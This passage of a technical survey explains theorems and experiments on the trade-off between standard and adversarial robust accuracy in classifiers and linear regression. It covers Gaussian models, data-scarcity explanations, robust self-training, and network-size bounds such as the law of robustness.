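A trade-off also arises in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives the exact curve for Gaussian inputs, again allowing unlimited data and computation. A linear model predicts x·θ, and an attacker with a Euclidean budget can move that prediction by ε‖θ‖ in whichever direction increases the error. If S is the mean squared error without an attack, the mean squared error under attack is

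$$S + 2\varepsilon\|\theta\|\sqrt{2S/\pi} + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2$$

Larger weights let the attacker change the prediction more, so the weights that minimize error under attack are smaller than the true ones. For example, suppose the true weights have length 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the attack budget is 0.5. The true weights give an error of 0.25 without an attack and 0.90 with one. Shrinking them to 73% of their size raises the ordinary error to 0.32 but lowers the attacked error to 0.79, the lowest possible.

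This trade-off differs from the one with imbalanced classes. In regression, shrinking the weights causes errors because the size of the output matters, whereas shrinking a linear classifier's weights by a common factor need not change any of its answers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) extends the calculation to an attacker who may use more of the budget on some inputs than on others, and examines how the curve varies with the number of features and the correlation between them.

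### Features with unequal noise

Two results from 2026 extend this theory, one to transformers and one to classifiers of any shape. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified form of the transformer, the network behind large language models. The network reads a list of labelled examples and then classifies a new input without changing its weights. It is trained on many such tasks, each a randomly rotated version of the same pair of Gaussian clouds. The attacker alters only the new input.

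Kumano proves that, with enough layers, the adversarially trained network approaches the best possible robust accuracy on unseen tasks as the number of tasks and the number of examples per task grow. An ordinarily trained network generally doesn't, even with unlimited data. In exchange for this robustness, the adversarially trained network has lower standard accuracy, and that loss also persists with unlimited data.

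The two classes are equally common here and the budget is Euclidean, a combination that produced no trade-off for round clouds. The difference lies in the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features move together. The best ordinary and robust classifiers weight the features as follows:

$$w_{\text{ordinary}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu \qquad\quad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

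The number τ grows with the attacker's budget and acts like extra noise in every feature. If all features are equally noisy, the extra noise shrinks every weight by the same factor, and the classifier's predictions stay the same. If some features are much less noisy than others, the extra noise changes their relative weights.

A simple example has two features, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The small feature predicts the class better, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the large feature. The best ordinary classifier gives the small feature 20 times the weight of the large one and reaches 98.7% standard accuracy. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can cut that accuracy to 1.2%, because a change of that size easily reverses the sign of a feature whose mean is only 0.2. The best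 robust classifier gives the small feature less than half the weight of the large one, and has 86.1% standard and 70.6% robust accuracy. The model of Tsipras and colleagues contains much the same conflict, but with 10,000 weak features in place of one small, precise feature.

Kumano also trained ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class tasks made from real images. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, another photograph collection, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, but results varied by almost four points from run to run, so the drop could be due to chance.

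### How far the boundary moves

*On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far the best robust decision boundary can lie from the best ordinary one, allowing classifiers of any shape. For two classes with suitably smooth probability densities, the distance is at most a constant times ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it may have corners. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the dimension of the data, which made it nearly useless for images with thousands of dimensions.

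Under this result, the loss shrinks with the budget ε, but a small ε doesn't guarantee a small loss in every problem, because the constants depend on the data. For smooth boundaries, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Morris and colleagues contrast their result with that of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as a result about linear classifiers. But Tsipras and colleagues' cap on robust accuracy holds for every classifier, so flexibility alone doesn't remove the conflict. The two results are compatible because the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' model takes only two values and therefore has no smooth density.

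The version of the theorem for finite training sets is even further from practice. It requires at least roughly (1/ε)^(1.5d) samples, which for CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255 is a number with more than 6,000 digits.

### Are real images like this?

People recognise pandas and trucks accurately, and a change of up to 8/255 to each pixel rarely changes their answer. If a person can do this, an accurate and robust classifier exists, so photographs cannot be like the data in these proofs, where accuracy and robustness conflict.

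Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Human vision would then show that a robust classifier can be as accurate as a person, but not that one can match the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose that accuracy when robust training removes those features.

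In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the infinity-norm distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance they found in each dataset. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget |
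|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, such as three of SVHN's 73,257 training images. Every distance is more than twice the perturbation budget, so no attacker within that budget can turn two images from different classes into the same image.

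Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are separated, there is always a classifier that is both robust and perfectly accurate. Suppose that examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that the classifier chooses the class containing the nearest possible example. If an attacker moves an input by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest measured distance between classes is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the perturbation usually allowed. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

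### What a finite sample can show about separation

The theorem applies to every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that close pairs must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets, and that high accuracy and robustness should therefore still be possible on those sets.

But data from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would easily pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features, two examples with different labels would typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature. Even the closest such pair would be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the budget of 0.06. By this measure the sample is much better separated than CIFAR-10, yet the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on the sample's distribution.

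Random points in thousands of dimensions are nearly always far apart in at least one dimension. An attacker only has to reach a region where another class is more likely, not an actual example of that class. Yang and colleagues rightly note that the classes in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated as distributions, because their bell curves overlap. But we can't tell from distances within a finite sample of photographs whether the classes they come from are separated as distributions. Human vision is better evidence that a good robust classifier exists.

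Yang and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on separation. On SVHN they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. With TRADES, at one setting, this raised standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, so the original network was evidently well below any limit the data imposes. The best ordinary network in the same comparison reached 96.66% standard accuracy, so dropout recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

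A learner may be unable to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any size of training set, there is a family of two-class problems in which each problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, but every learner averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family. A simple learner still finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy. The family depends on the size of the training set, so this is a result about insufficient data. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) identifies a different obstacle, which is that a network may need a size exponential in the number of dimensions to represent the robust classifier.

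### Changes that alter the right answer

Every argument so far has assumed that a change within the budget does not alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) found that this is often false on MNIST. The researchers' program took a digit, searched for the training image of a different digit that most resembled it after small rotations and shifts, and made the original look as much like that image as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

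| Budget (infinity norm) | Method | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

In the standard MNIST dataset, images of different digits are more than 0.7 apart, so the dataset counts as separated at a perturbation budget of 0.3. People nevertheless saw a different digit in about a quarter of the altered images. MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits and mostly lacks the ambiguous shapes between a three and a five.

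At such budgets, a network can achieve high robust accuracy by giving altered images the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network certified to be 87% accurate on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 images that their program altered within that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with the people 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images that people would label differently after the change.

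Undefended networks did better on these images. Of the images that people relabelled at 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label for 33%, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 gave it for none. Yet both scored 99% on the clean digits. Excessive robustness did little harm to standard accuracy on MNIST because the test set has hardly any of the ambiguous digits on which it causes errors.

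A better budget can't fully solve the problem, because distance in pixels doesn't match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of Euclidean length 19. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A network whose predictions withstand every change of that size must give both photographs the same label. The distance measure is also unlikely to have a simple fix. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure which always matched human labels would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could classify any input by finding its nearest labelled example.

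For photographs, the known label-changing perturbations in the infinity norm are larger than the usual budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, that makes a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. On CIFAR-10, they cite changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget, that reliably fool people. Label changes are a serious problem for robustness claims at large budgets, but there is little sign that they explain the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

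## Proofs that too little data can cause the trade-off

The trade-offs in the last section persist even with unlimited data, whereas one caused by too little data should disappear as the training set grows. Some theorems about limited data prove that robust accuracy takes more data than standard accuracy. Others prove that robust training on limited data lowers standard accuracy, and only these explain the trade-off.

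### How many more examples robustness takes

The best-known theorem is about robust accuracy only. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) consider two equally common Gaussian classes in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The length of θ is √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1. Each feature has noise with standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). The learner doesn't know θ.

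A single labelled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the result as its weights. Each weight is very noisy, but the noise mostly cancels over thousands of features. For robustness to an infinity-norm budget ε, the learner can average these products over n examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this gives 99% robust accuracy once n reaches a constant times ε²√d, for budgets between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also prove that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer examples. If n is below another constant times ε²√d / log d, expected robust accuracy is at best barely above 50%, which a classifier can reach by always giving the same answer.

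Suppose there are 3,072 features, as in a CIFAR-10 image, each with a mean of 1 or −1 and a variance of 20. A classifier trained on one example has more than 99% standard accuracy. If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.25, its robust accuracy is only about 60%, because the attacker can exploit every weight, including those that are mostly noise. Averaging four examples raises robust accuracy above 99%. That is only four times as much data, but the multiple grows with the square root of the number of features.

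In this model, the same averaging rule works for both standard and robust classification, and more examples improve accuracy on both, so nothing makes a robust learner less accurate on ordinary inputs. The theorem is consistent with the large gap between training and test robust accuracy that Schmidt and colleagues also observed on CIFAR-10. But it doesn't explain why robust networks have lower standard accuracy than ordinary ones.

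The need for extra data also depends on the type of data. In a second model, every feature is exactly +1 or −1 and matches the example's class slightly more often than not. Again, one training example gives good standard accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs no extra data to be robust, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is comparatively easy to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

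The worst-case theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* is about robust accuracy too, and doesn't say that robust training would lower standard accuracy.

### The staircase

Raghunathan and colleagues addressed standard accuracy directly in 2019, using an example in which the task is to predict a number y from a number x. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, for which y is x plus some noise. An attacker may shift a whole number up or down by a fixed step smaller than one half without changing the right answer. The true rule is therefore a staircase, flat around each whole number with a jump in between. This rule is both robust and the most accurate.

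Ordinary training on a few examples produces a straight line, which is right at every whole number and slightly wrong only at the rare inputs beside them. Robust training requires the curve to be flat around each training example, and a smoothness penalty determines its shape everywhere else. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1 and 5, the labels contain no noise and the attacker's step is tiny. The line correctly predicts 2 at x = 2 and 7 at x = 7. The smoothest curve that is flat around all three examples predicts about 1.6 at x = 2. At x = 7 it predicts about 5, because the curve has almost no slope as it passes the last example.

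With enough data, the training set includes every whole number and all the steps are in the right places. Robust training then has lower error than ordinary training, because it also gets the rare inputs right. Raghunathan and colleagues simulate the two cases with 40 and 25,000 examples. The training loss is convex, so a failure of optimisation can't explain the drop in accuracy when data are scarce. Adding random allowed shifts instead of the worst ones causes a similar drop.

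If the true rule is a flat line instead, robust training has the lower error at every sample size, because the flatness it enforces is correct everywhere and helps average out the noise. Scarce data therefore cause a trade-off only if the robust rule is more complicated than some other rule that is nearly right on ordinary inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues compare the flat case to MNIST and the staircase to CIFAR-10.

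### A correct example that increases the error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect in linear regression, where the arithmetic takes only a few lines. The correct output for an input x is exactly x·θ*, without noise, and no allowed perturbation changes it. The true weights θ* are therefore perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The learner has fewer examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and it chooses the set with the smallest Euclidean length.

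Take three uncorrelated features with mean zero and true weights (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with answer 1, so the learner chooses the weights (0, 0, 1). It has seen nothing of the first two features and gives them no weight. The mean squared error is the sum, over features, of the feature's variance times the squared error in its weight. If the first two features have variances 1 and 4, this is

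$$1\times(1-0)^2 + 4\times(0-0)^2 = 1$$

Now add the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct answer, which is also 1. The first two weights must now sum to 1, and the shortest solution sets each to one half. The first weight has improved, but the second was exactly right and is now wrong. The second feature also varies more, so mistakes in its weight are more costly:

$$1\times\left(1-\tfrac12\right)^2 + 4\times\left(0-\tfrac12\right)^2 = 1.25$$

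Adding a correct example raised the error by a quarter. If both variances were 1, adding it would have lowered the error from 1 to 0.5.

The extra example lies far from the original one, but a small perturbation has the same effect. Any input on the line between (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) has the answer 1, so a tiny step along that line preserves the answer. Fitting the perturbed example also forces the first two weights to sum to 1.

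Theorem 1 in the paper gives the change in error for any set of extra examples. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. Let v be the part of the true weights that the learner recovers only because of the extra examples, and let w be the part it still can't see. Then

$$E_{\text{without extra}} - E_{\text{with extra}} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

The term vᵀΣv, the benefit of the new information, is never negative. The other term can be negative, because a correction in one direction can add to the errors that remain in other directions. In the example, v is (½, ½, 0) and w is (½, −½, 0). The benefit is 1.25 and the other term is −1.5, so the error rises by 0.25.

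Raghunathan and colleagues list three conditions, each of which guarantees that extra examples do no harm:

- All directions vary equally, so that Σ is the identity matrix.
- The original and extra examples together span the whole space, which leaves nothing unseen.
- There is a single extra example, and it lies along an eigenvector of Σ.

The spanning condition is the simplest form of the data explanation. Given as many independent examples as features, the learner recovers the true weights exactly and the loss disappears. The loss also disappears when Σ makes all directions vary equally, because choosing the shortest weights is then a sensible way to fill in what the data leave open. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore attribute the increase in error to the wrong "inductive bias", meaning the learner's preference among rules that fit the data equally well. In this example, the loss requires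 both a shortage of data and a poor training objective, so the two are not rival explanations.

Training a deep network doesn't produce the shortest weights in any such simple sense, so the formula can't predict the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But it does show that giving a learner true information about the task can make it less accurate, which refutes a natural objection to the data explanation.

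### Robust self-training removes the loss

Unlabelled inputs should help if the problem is that the learner fills in the unseen directions badly, because they show how much each direction varies. In robust self-training, an ordinary model learns from the labelled examples and then labels a large set of unlabelled inputs. A second model then trains robustly on both sets. Other researchers had proposed the method to raise robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression it also protects accuracy on ordinary inputs.

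In their version, the second model must fit the labelled examples exactly and give the same output for an input and all its allowed perturbations. Among the weights that satisfy these constraints, it chooses those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest, on average, to the ordinary model's:

$$\min_{\theta}\; (\theta-\theta_{\text{ordinary}})^\top\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ordinary}})$$

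The resulting weights have an ordinary error no higher than that of the ordinary model, and their robust error equals their ordinary error.

In the three-feature example, suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the attacker can add or subtract (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which never changes the right answer. The constraints again force the first two weights to sum to 1, but robust self-training takes the variances into account and changes the weight of the high-variance feature as little as possible.

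| Training method | Weights | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Extra example, shortest weights | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Robust self-training | (0.8, 0.2, 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Fitting the extra example with the smallest-norm weights lowers robust error by 0.80 but raises ordinary error by 0.25. Robust self-training lowers both errors.

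The general proof is essentially Pythagoras's theorem. The distance between two sets of weights is defined by how much their predictions differ on typical inputs. The weights that satisfy the constraints form a flat surface, which contains the true weights. Robust self-training moves from the ordinary model to the nearest point on that surface, which can't be further from the true weights than the ordinary model was. In the example, the ordinary model's squared distance from the true weights is 1. The squared length of the move is 0.8, so the squared distance that remains is 0.2.

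The theorem compares robust self-training with an ordinary model trained without unlabelled data. It assumes noiseless labels, unlimited unlabelled data and a true rule that is robust. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate rule changes its answer under attack, so it would lie off the surface and the argument would fail. In simulations of the staircase problem, where the labels are noisy, Raghunathan and colleagues found that 1,000 unlabelled inputs removed most of the loss.

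### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that the gap in accuracy between ordinary and robust models can grow as the training set grows. If scarce data were the only cause of the trade-off, the gap should shrink. They study two equally common Gaussian classes, where feature j has mean μ_j in one class and −μ_j in the other. The loss is linear, −y(w·x), where y is the label and each weight must lie between −W and W. Large weights of the right sign lower the average loss, so it isn't the same as the share of wrong answers.

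With this loss, ordinary training gives the feature full weight, with the same sign as the average of yx_j over the training examples. Robust training must allow for an attacker who can shift the feature by ε, so it should give the feature full weight only if the absolute value of that average is larger than ε, and otherwise no weight.

When the average is smaller than ε, Chen and colleagues' formula mistakenly assigns full weight with the opposite sign, although zero is better. Correcting this halves the reported gap but doesn't change the shape of its curve. The table gives the corrected gap in expected loss on ordinary inputs for one feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, with W = 1. An ordinary model with unlimited data has a loss of −1, so a gap of 1 means the robust model has learned nothing.

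| Training examples | Budget 0.5 | Budget 0.9 | Budget 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

When the budget is below the mean, the gap grows at first, because ordinary training needs less data to learn the feature's sign than robust training needs to determine that the feature is strong enough to use. The gap closes with more data, but the amount required increases without limit as the budget approaches the mean. When the budget exceeds the mean, the gap only grows. More data make it clearer that the attack can overpower the feature, so robust training almost always drops it.

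The large-budget case supports the idea of an inherent trade-off more than it contradicts the data explanation. Robust training is still improving on its own objective, but the best robust rule doesn't use the feature. Raghunathan and colleagues similarly note that such perturbations are large enough to change the right answer. However, a budget too small to notice in an image can still exceed the mean of a weak feature. With many features, the gap that remains with unlimited data comes only from those whose mean is no larger than the budget. Whether extra photographs would close the gap therefore depends on how much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from such features, which the theorem doesn't establish.

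Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, go further and ask whether more data can make the robust model itself worse on ordinary inputs. For the same Gaussian classes, they describe three regimes. More data always help against a weak attacker but eventually hurt against a strong one, whose budget exceeds the means. In between, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data are added, a pattern called "double descent".

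The theorem on double descent relies on the same incorrect formula. With the correct weight of zero, the robust model's loss falls steadily with more data whenever the budget is below every feature's mean, so the middle regime disappears, though the harm from a strong attacker remains. Simulations that count wrong answers instead of using the formula still give some evidence for a middle regime. Min and colleagues simulated one feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and found that for budgets between 0.7 and 1.0 the error on ordinary inputs first rose with more data and then fell.

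Their cleanest proof also measures error by the number of wrong answers. The inputs are points at N positions along a line, with the positive class at height μ above the line and the negative class the same distance below. The learner draws a boundary made of horizontal steps and keeps it as close to the line as its training examples allow. Robustness around a positive example requires the boundary to pass at least ε below that point. If ε is greater than 2μ, the boundary also passes below the negative point at the same position and misclassifies it. Each newly sampled position adds another such error. With ten positions, the expected error on ordinary inputs is 5% after one example and about 33% after ten, and it approaches 50% as more examples are added. If ε is less than 2μ, the error is zero for any number of examples.

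With a budget above 2μ, the attacker can move a point of one class past the nearest point of the other. Yang and colleagues measured distances on CIFAR-10 and found no sign of this at a budget of 8/255, although their measurements can't rule out overlap between the underlying distributions.

In linear regression, the gap can widen with more data and still remain small. For one Gaussian input, Chen and colleagues found that the gap grew with more data even at a budget of 0.05. With a single example, the gap is minus infinity, because ordinary regression can produce enormous weights and robust regression restrains them. Much of the growth therefore comes from ordinary regression improving as data is added. With unlimited data, the robust model's extra squared error at that budget is only about 0.002, compared with a noise variance of 1.

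### When robust training fails at robustness too

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that with few examples, adversarial training can fail to improve robustness. All the results so far assume that it does improve it. In their model, one feature is r/2 or −r/2, depending on the class, and the other d − 1 features are noise. The attacker can change only the informative feature, and by less than r/2, so a classifier that uses only the sign of that feature is perfectly accurate and robust.

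The learner has fewer examples than noise features, so it can separate the classes using the noise features alone. It picks the linear classifier with the widest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. Adversarial training moves every example towards the true boundary along the informative feature. That feature then contributes less to the margin, so the learner puts more of its weight on the noise features.

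With σ = 1 for the noise features, the error under a test budget ε_test after training with a budget ε_train is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sqrt{(d-1)/n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The error rises with the training budget whatever the test budget is. A test budget of zero gives the error on ordinary inputs, so the theorem covers standard accuracy as well.

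For example, Clarysse and colleagues use d = 1,000, n = 50 and r = 12 in a simulation. With these values, ordinary training gives an error rate of almost zero on ordinary inputs and about 2% under an attack of size 4.5. Adversarial training against attacks of that size raises the ordinary error to about 2% and the error under attack to about 30%.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. They pasted birds onto backgrounds, let the attacker brighten or darken the bird, and trained a network to tell water birds from land birds. Adversarial training lowered robust accuracy with fewer than about 200 training images and raised it with more. With the smaller training sets, it made the network slightly less sensitive to the lighting, but the additional mistakes on unaltered images outweighed this benefit.

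Scarce data clearly causes the loss in standard accuracy here, but the conditions differ from those behind the usual CIFAR-10 figures. The attacks are visible and aimed at the object itself, and adversarial training harms robust accuracy only when the sample is small. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with a budget of 8/255, adversarial training greatly raises robust accuracy. The shared mechanism is that robust training makes the informative feature less useful for fitting the training set, so the learner relies more on accidental patterns.

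### Exponential amounts of data

The most extreme claim about data comes from Zhang, Wu and Huang (2022), in *How Many Data Are Needed for Robust Learning?*. They measure robustness by a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving an input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. A small L guarantees robustness. Their Theorem 4.1 is about error on unperturbed inputs. For any learner limited to functions with constant L, and any target e up to ¼, there is a data distribution on which the expected squared error exceeds the unavoidable noise by at least e unless

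$$n \ge \tfrac12\left(\frac{2L}{1-2e}\right)^{d}$$

With L = 1, e = ¼ and the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, the bound has about 1,850 digits.

The proof fills the input space with an enormous number of well-separated points and gives them arbitrary labels. A learner trained on fewer than half of these points has no information about the labels of the rest. This is equally true of a learner with no smoothness limit, and the bound rises with L, so it is higher for less robust learners. The theorem shows that some smooth learning problems require an impractical amount of data in high dimensions. It doesn't show that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, so it can't explain a difference in standard accuracy between the two.

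Zhang and colleagues also prove that too much data can hurt. If a function fits the noisy labels of n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise justifies, its Lipschitz constant must be at least proportional to n^(1/d), because more points in a bounded space lie closer together. This effect is negligible for image data. With 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.0035 for 50,000 examples and only 1.007 for a billion.

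## Proofs about network size and the training objective

Even with plenty of data and well-separated classes, adversarial training may fail to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The network may be too small to represent it, or the training objective may favour a different one. Most of the theorems about network size prove limits on robust accuracy, which do not by themselves imply a loss of standard accuracy. The evidence that the objective is responsible comes more from experiments.

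### Trade-offs that only simple classifiers face

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) accepts human vision as evidence that robust image classifiers exist, but suggests that they may have to be more complex than ordinary ones.

The first of two examples uses the same kind of data as Schmidt and colleagues' second model, with features of +1 or −1 that each match the label 51% of the time. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5. A linear classifier that uses one feature is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. One that adds up 101 features is right 58% of the time, but almost never under attack, because at least 76 of the 101 features would have to match the label. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier whose weights are all 0 or 1 obeys

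$$\text{robust accuracy} \le (\text{standard error})^{\gamma}$$

where γ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the number of features. As the standard error approaches zero, so does robust accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each feature, as in Schmidt and colleagues' model, escapes the trade-off completely. The data allow both kinds of accuracy, and only the restriction to linear classifiers rules it out.

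In the second example, the robust classifier has to be exponentially more complex than the ordinary one. Each input contains a string of n bits, and the label is a function of the string that takes exponential time to compute. The input also contains one faint feature that reveals the label. An ordinary classifier that uses this feature is always right, but an attacker can reverse the feature. A robust classifier can instead round the bits and look up the label in a table, which has about 10³⁰ entries for 100 bits.

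A network too small to compute the function can't get much above 50% robust accuracy. To reach even 50%, it must ignore the faint feature, which lowers its standard accuracy from 100% to about 50%. The small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD did something similar when they gave every image the same label. Nakkiran concedes that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature, but notes that the function only needs to be too hard for the networks in use.

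Measurements partly support the idea. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that image classifiers with a weaker preference for simple functions were generally more robust to gradient-based attacks such as PGD. A stronger preference could instead help against Pixle, an attack that uses only the network's output scores.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, put a number on the size required. Like Zhang, Wu and Huang, they measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, which is small for a smooth function. Suppose a function with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions, and its mean squared training error is below the variance σ² of the label noise by a margin m. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

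$$L \;\ge\; \frac{m}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

To keep L near 1, the function needs about nd parameters, whereas n are typically enough to fit the data without smoothness.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of Gaussians and many other high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore can't output both +1 and −1 often, since one of them has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). If each of the n labels is randomly +1 or −1, the chance that the function matches all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, so probably none of them fits all the labels unless p is at least about nd/L².

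For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, but this count is very sensitive to its assumptions. Images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller "effective dimension" in place of d. They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. Without the isoperimetry assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only that about n parameters are necessary.

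| Assumption about CIFAR-10 images | Parameters required |
|---|---|
| Isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions | 154 million |
| Isoperimetry with an effective dimension of 40 | 2 million |
| None, apart from bounded inputs | 50,000 |

Wu and colleagues note that a network with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, which suggests that the highest figure is too high.

For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke take an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and predict that one to ten million parameters are needed. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, and raise the possibility that good robust models don't exist yet because current networks are too small. But that prediction assumes an effective dimension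 in the thousands. With the estimate of 40 that they also cite, 560 million parameters would be enough, which is within the size range of the robust networks they describe.

Even a reliable count wouldn't settle whether small networks lose standard accuracy, because the law applies only to functions that fit the training labels more closely than the noise justifies. The best possible predictor has error equal to the noise, so the law doesn't apply to it. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid the law. They also suggest, in a discussion they call highly speculative, that "noise" could mean the difficult part of the task. A small robust network would then get the difficult images wrong.

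Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee accuracy on new images either. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters suffice by constructing a function with a smooth bump around each training example. This function fits the training set but is zero outside the bumps.

They called the relation between smoothness, training error and robust test error an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves one link. Test error can't fall below the noise level, so a smooth function that fits the training set more closely than the noise level must have a higher robust error on new data than on the training data. The paper's lower bound for L grows only as n^(1/d), which is negligible for image data, and doesn't involve the number of parameters.

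### Robust on the training set, fragile on new images

Li and colleagues treat robustness on the training set and robustness on new inputs as separate problems, and find that the two can require vastly different network sizes.

If training examples of different classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move each example by less than r/2, a network with about Nd parameters, times logarithmic factors, can classify all N examples robustly. For CIFAR-10, Nd is again about 154 million. This is an upper bound on the number of parameters needed, and the proven lower bound is only about √(Nd), or roughly 12,000.

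Li and colleagues prove that even when classes are well separated, standard accuracy on new inputs can require an exponentially large network. Networks of moderate size classify photographs well, so photographs must have more structure than separation alone. Li and colleagues therefore add the strong assumption that a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

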